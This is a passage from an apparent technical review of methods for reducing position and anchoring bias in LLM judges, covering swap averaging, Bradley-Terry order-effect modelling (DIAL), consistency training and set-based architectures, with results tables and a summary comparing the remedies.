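*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared ways of combining a judge's results from both orders. Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of answers from RewardBench. Taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, with a tie counted as half right. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%, but raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner adds more error than a tie. Reporting the strength of the preference instead of a winner gave 73.2% accuracy and lowered the squared error to between 0.207 and 0.222.

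Using the whole distribution helps with single scores too. The probability-weighted average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered both single scores and pairs. Much of the difference came from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. In 69% of those ties, the better answer had the higher average score.

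The method requires token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. There is also less variation to average over when the model gives its reasons before its verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on RewardBench was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it gave reasons first.

### More than two options

Two answers can be arranged in only two orders, but four can be arranged in 24 and five in 120. Rotating the list requires fewer orders, so four answers need only four (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC). Each answer then appears once in each position, though A still comes directly before B in three of the four.

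Even rotation multiplies the computation by the number of options. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) uses a model that picks an image from a list to compare rotation with a correction that needs five calibration examples and then a single pass. With eight candidates, the single-pass correction was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than rotation in one test, but rotation was 4.8 points more accurate in a test with adversarial cases.

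For rubrics, a few random orders of the score descriptions seem to be enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compares ten balanced orders, ten random orders and ten repetitions of the usual order. Scores from balanced and random orders agreed about equally well with human grades in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Balanced orders did better than the usual order in 8 of the 12, mostly with strongly biased judges, and raised the correlation with human grades by up to 0.083. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Part of the gain probably comes from averaging over different prompts rather than from removing the bias.

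### Estimating the order effect

Swapping doubles the number of calls, and existing data may show most pairs in only one order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, estimate the order effect statistically. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores, and add an order effect for each judge:

log-odds that a judge prefers i to j = score of i − score of j ± the judge's order effect

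The sign is plus if i comes first and minus if it comes second. The model can sometimes estimate the order effect even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge always sees A before B, B before C, and A before C, and the observed log-odds of the first one winning are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6. Without an order effect, A's lead over C would be 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. That sum includes the order effect twice, while the observed 1.6 includes it once, so the effect is 0.5 and the real leads are 0.7, 0.4 and 1.1. With only two competitors, always in the same order, the model couldn't separate the order effect from the real lead.

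Cai and colleagues also explain why averaging probabilities over both orders doesn't fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which leads have to add up. For example, if the first-place bonus is 2, A leads B by 1, and B leads C by 1, the averaged probabilities imply that A leads B by 0.45 and B leads C by 0.45. A should then lead C by 0.90, but the averaged probabilities imply a lead of 1.05. The mismatch is negligible when the bonus is small.

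DIAL's second step uses a limited number of human comparisons to calibrate the judges' shared ranking. The simplest version multiplies the judges' consensus scores by one number learned from those comparisons. If people share the judges' consensus, the expected excess prediction error with n human comparisons is about 1/(2n). Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone gives about 19/(2n), because it requires estimating 19 score differences instead of one number. If people don't share the consensus, some error remains however many human comparisons are added, because multiplying every score by the same number can only stretch or shrink the gaps between scores, or reverse the ranking. An adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the consensus, and chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weight would predict human choices left out of the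 fit.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. In one test of their method, DIAL, they used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the order in only 5% of comparisons. A model that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable, even when they added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 models to rank, DIAL's rankings agreed well with people's even when there were few human comparisons. The model based on human comparisons alone needed 800 of them to give a finite estimate in every trial. With 800 or more, a rival method that also started from the judges' consensus did about as well as adaptive DIAL, and slightly better with 3,200.

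A developer who can show every pair in both orders needs the correction less. The model also assumes that each judge has one fixed order effect, but the effect can depend on the task. *BayesJudge* estimates it for judges comparing summaries, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for judges comparing factual answers. Negative values mean that the judge favours the second position, and the two papers' scales may not match exactly.

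| Judge | Summaries | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | +0.05 |

Applying Claude Haiku 4.5's correction for summaries to factual answers would create a bias where there was almost none.

### Biases that comparisons can't reveal

Xu and colleagues show that comparisons alone can reveal a position effect but not a preference for a fixed feature of an answer, such as its length. If long answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may prefer long answers. Raising the estimated quality of every long answer by 0.3 and lowering the judge's estimated preference for length by 0.3 doesn't change any of the predicted results. In their tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about which explanation was right.

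Swapping the order doesn't reduce a judge's bias toward wordy answers. Biased judges looking for the five best answers among 30 found 61% of them, with or without a vote across both orders. Correcting for wordiness raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the judge, because the researchers had made sure that wordiness and quality were unrelated. On real summaries, where people scored longer ones higher, correcting for length lowered the share from 52% to 43%. Showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content solves this problem by making its preference for length measurable.

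The same reasoning should apply to prior scores. If every draft is shown with its own genuine score, a low grade may reflect a weak draft or the influence of that score. Kapetanovic and colleagues separated the two by showing the same draft with different scores, but a developer who can do that can usually leave the score out instead.

### Training judges to be consistent

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning that earned a reward. The basic version rewarded each correct verdict, while a stricter version rewarded the judge only when it was right with the answers in both orders. They also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, so it can't favour a position but can give tied scores. The table shows results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs from PPE Correctness,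 where one answer is objectively right.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% |

The stricter reward made verdicts more consistent, but the accuracy of a single verdict was about 58% with either reward. If a flip and a tie both count as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the best pairwise judge 58.3%, although Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge does best. The pointwise judge decided 19 percentage points more of the pairs, but only about half of those extra decisions were right.

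*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that directly rewards a model for giving the same answer when the options are reordered. The model answers each question with its options in several orders, and training reinforces an answer only if its reward is above the average across all those orders. On JudgeBench, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's consistency from 45.5% to 62.6% and its accuracy from 43.9% to 50.4%. With the new method, they were 70.0% and 60.1%. The larger Qwen3-32B was slightly more consistent with the new method than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its accuracy on JudgeBench was 2 points lower.

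The improvement only partly carries over, even to closely related changes. During training, an answer's label changed along with its position. On PreferenceBench, the trained Llama-3.1-8B was 87.2% consistent when both changed, 66.9% when only the order changed and 62.8% when only the labels did. There is therefore little reason to expect the training to protect against anchors it never included. Neither Whitehouse and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested prior scores or numbers in the prompt. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge against a wider set of influences, including length, format and which model wrote the answer, and report that some of these biases fell.

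### Models that read options as a set

Changing the architecture can remove order effects completely. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) makes two changes to ordinary language models. It starts every option from the same position number, so none is first, and it prevents tokens in one option from using information from the others. Text after the options, including the model's answer, can still draw on all of them. With these changes, swapping two options doesn't affect the result.

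The tests covered five small models and four multiple-choice datasets. On ARC-Challenge, an ordinary Gemma 2B model trained for the task answered 56% of questions correctly on average, but only 27% correctly in every order tested. The adapted version scored 65% on both measures. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the adapted version beat a single run of the ordinary model in 18 and a majority vote over many orders in 16, using a fraction of the computation the vote required.

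The adapted models need fine-tuning. They also need higher numerical precision, because rounding errors can otherwise make the order matter again. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that provides the same guarantee without retraining, with a small loss of accuracy. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial judge can't apply them.

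Egressy and Stühmer tested multiple-choice questions, not grading. Comparing long answers may be harder if the model can't relate one to another as it reads them, and *Seeing the Options* (2026) cites evidence that judges choose differently when there is no interaction between candidates. A set architecture also doesn't protect against a prior score, because the score is ordinary text whether it belongs to one option or to the whole prompt.

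### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the anchor | Any anchor in the prompt | Works by construction; instructions to ignore information moved answers further from blinded ones | Extra calls; lost evidence | Clues in the text; search tools; mistakes that two reviewers share |
| Judge blind, then add the information | Anchoring by useful evidence | Indirect, from averaging forecasts with prices | A second step and a rule for combining | A model that sees both may overrule the blind answer |
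| Warnings and other prompt changes | Anchors that have to stay | Mixed | Usually a few extra tokens | Grades can drop as much as before |
| Swap two answers and average | Position bias in pairs | 73.1% accuracy instead of 56.7% in one test | Two calls; token probabilities | Calling disagreements ties wastes information; length bias remains |
| Use several rubric orders | Position bias in rubrics | Better than one order in 8 of 12 cases | Three to five calls | Little gain for weakly biased judges |
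| Use the whole score distribution | Ties and rounding | More accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons | Token probabilities | An anchor shifts the average too |
| DIAL | Order effects in unbalanced data; differences from human preferences | Stable with 5% of comparisons swapped | Many judgments and some human labels | A judge's order effect can change with the task |
| Train for consistency | Position bias | Flips fell from 36.8% to 28.7% with a stricter reward | Retraining | Weaker when only the order or only the labels change; untested on numeric anchors |
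| Read options as a set | All effects of option order | Same answer in every order | Access to the model; sometimes fine-tuning | No effect on anchors; Set-LLM untested as a judge |
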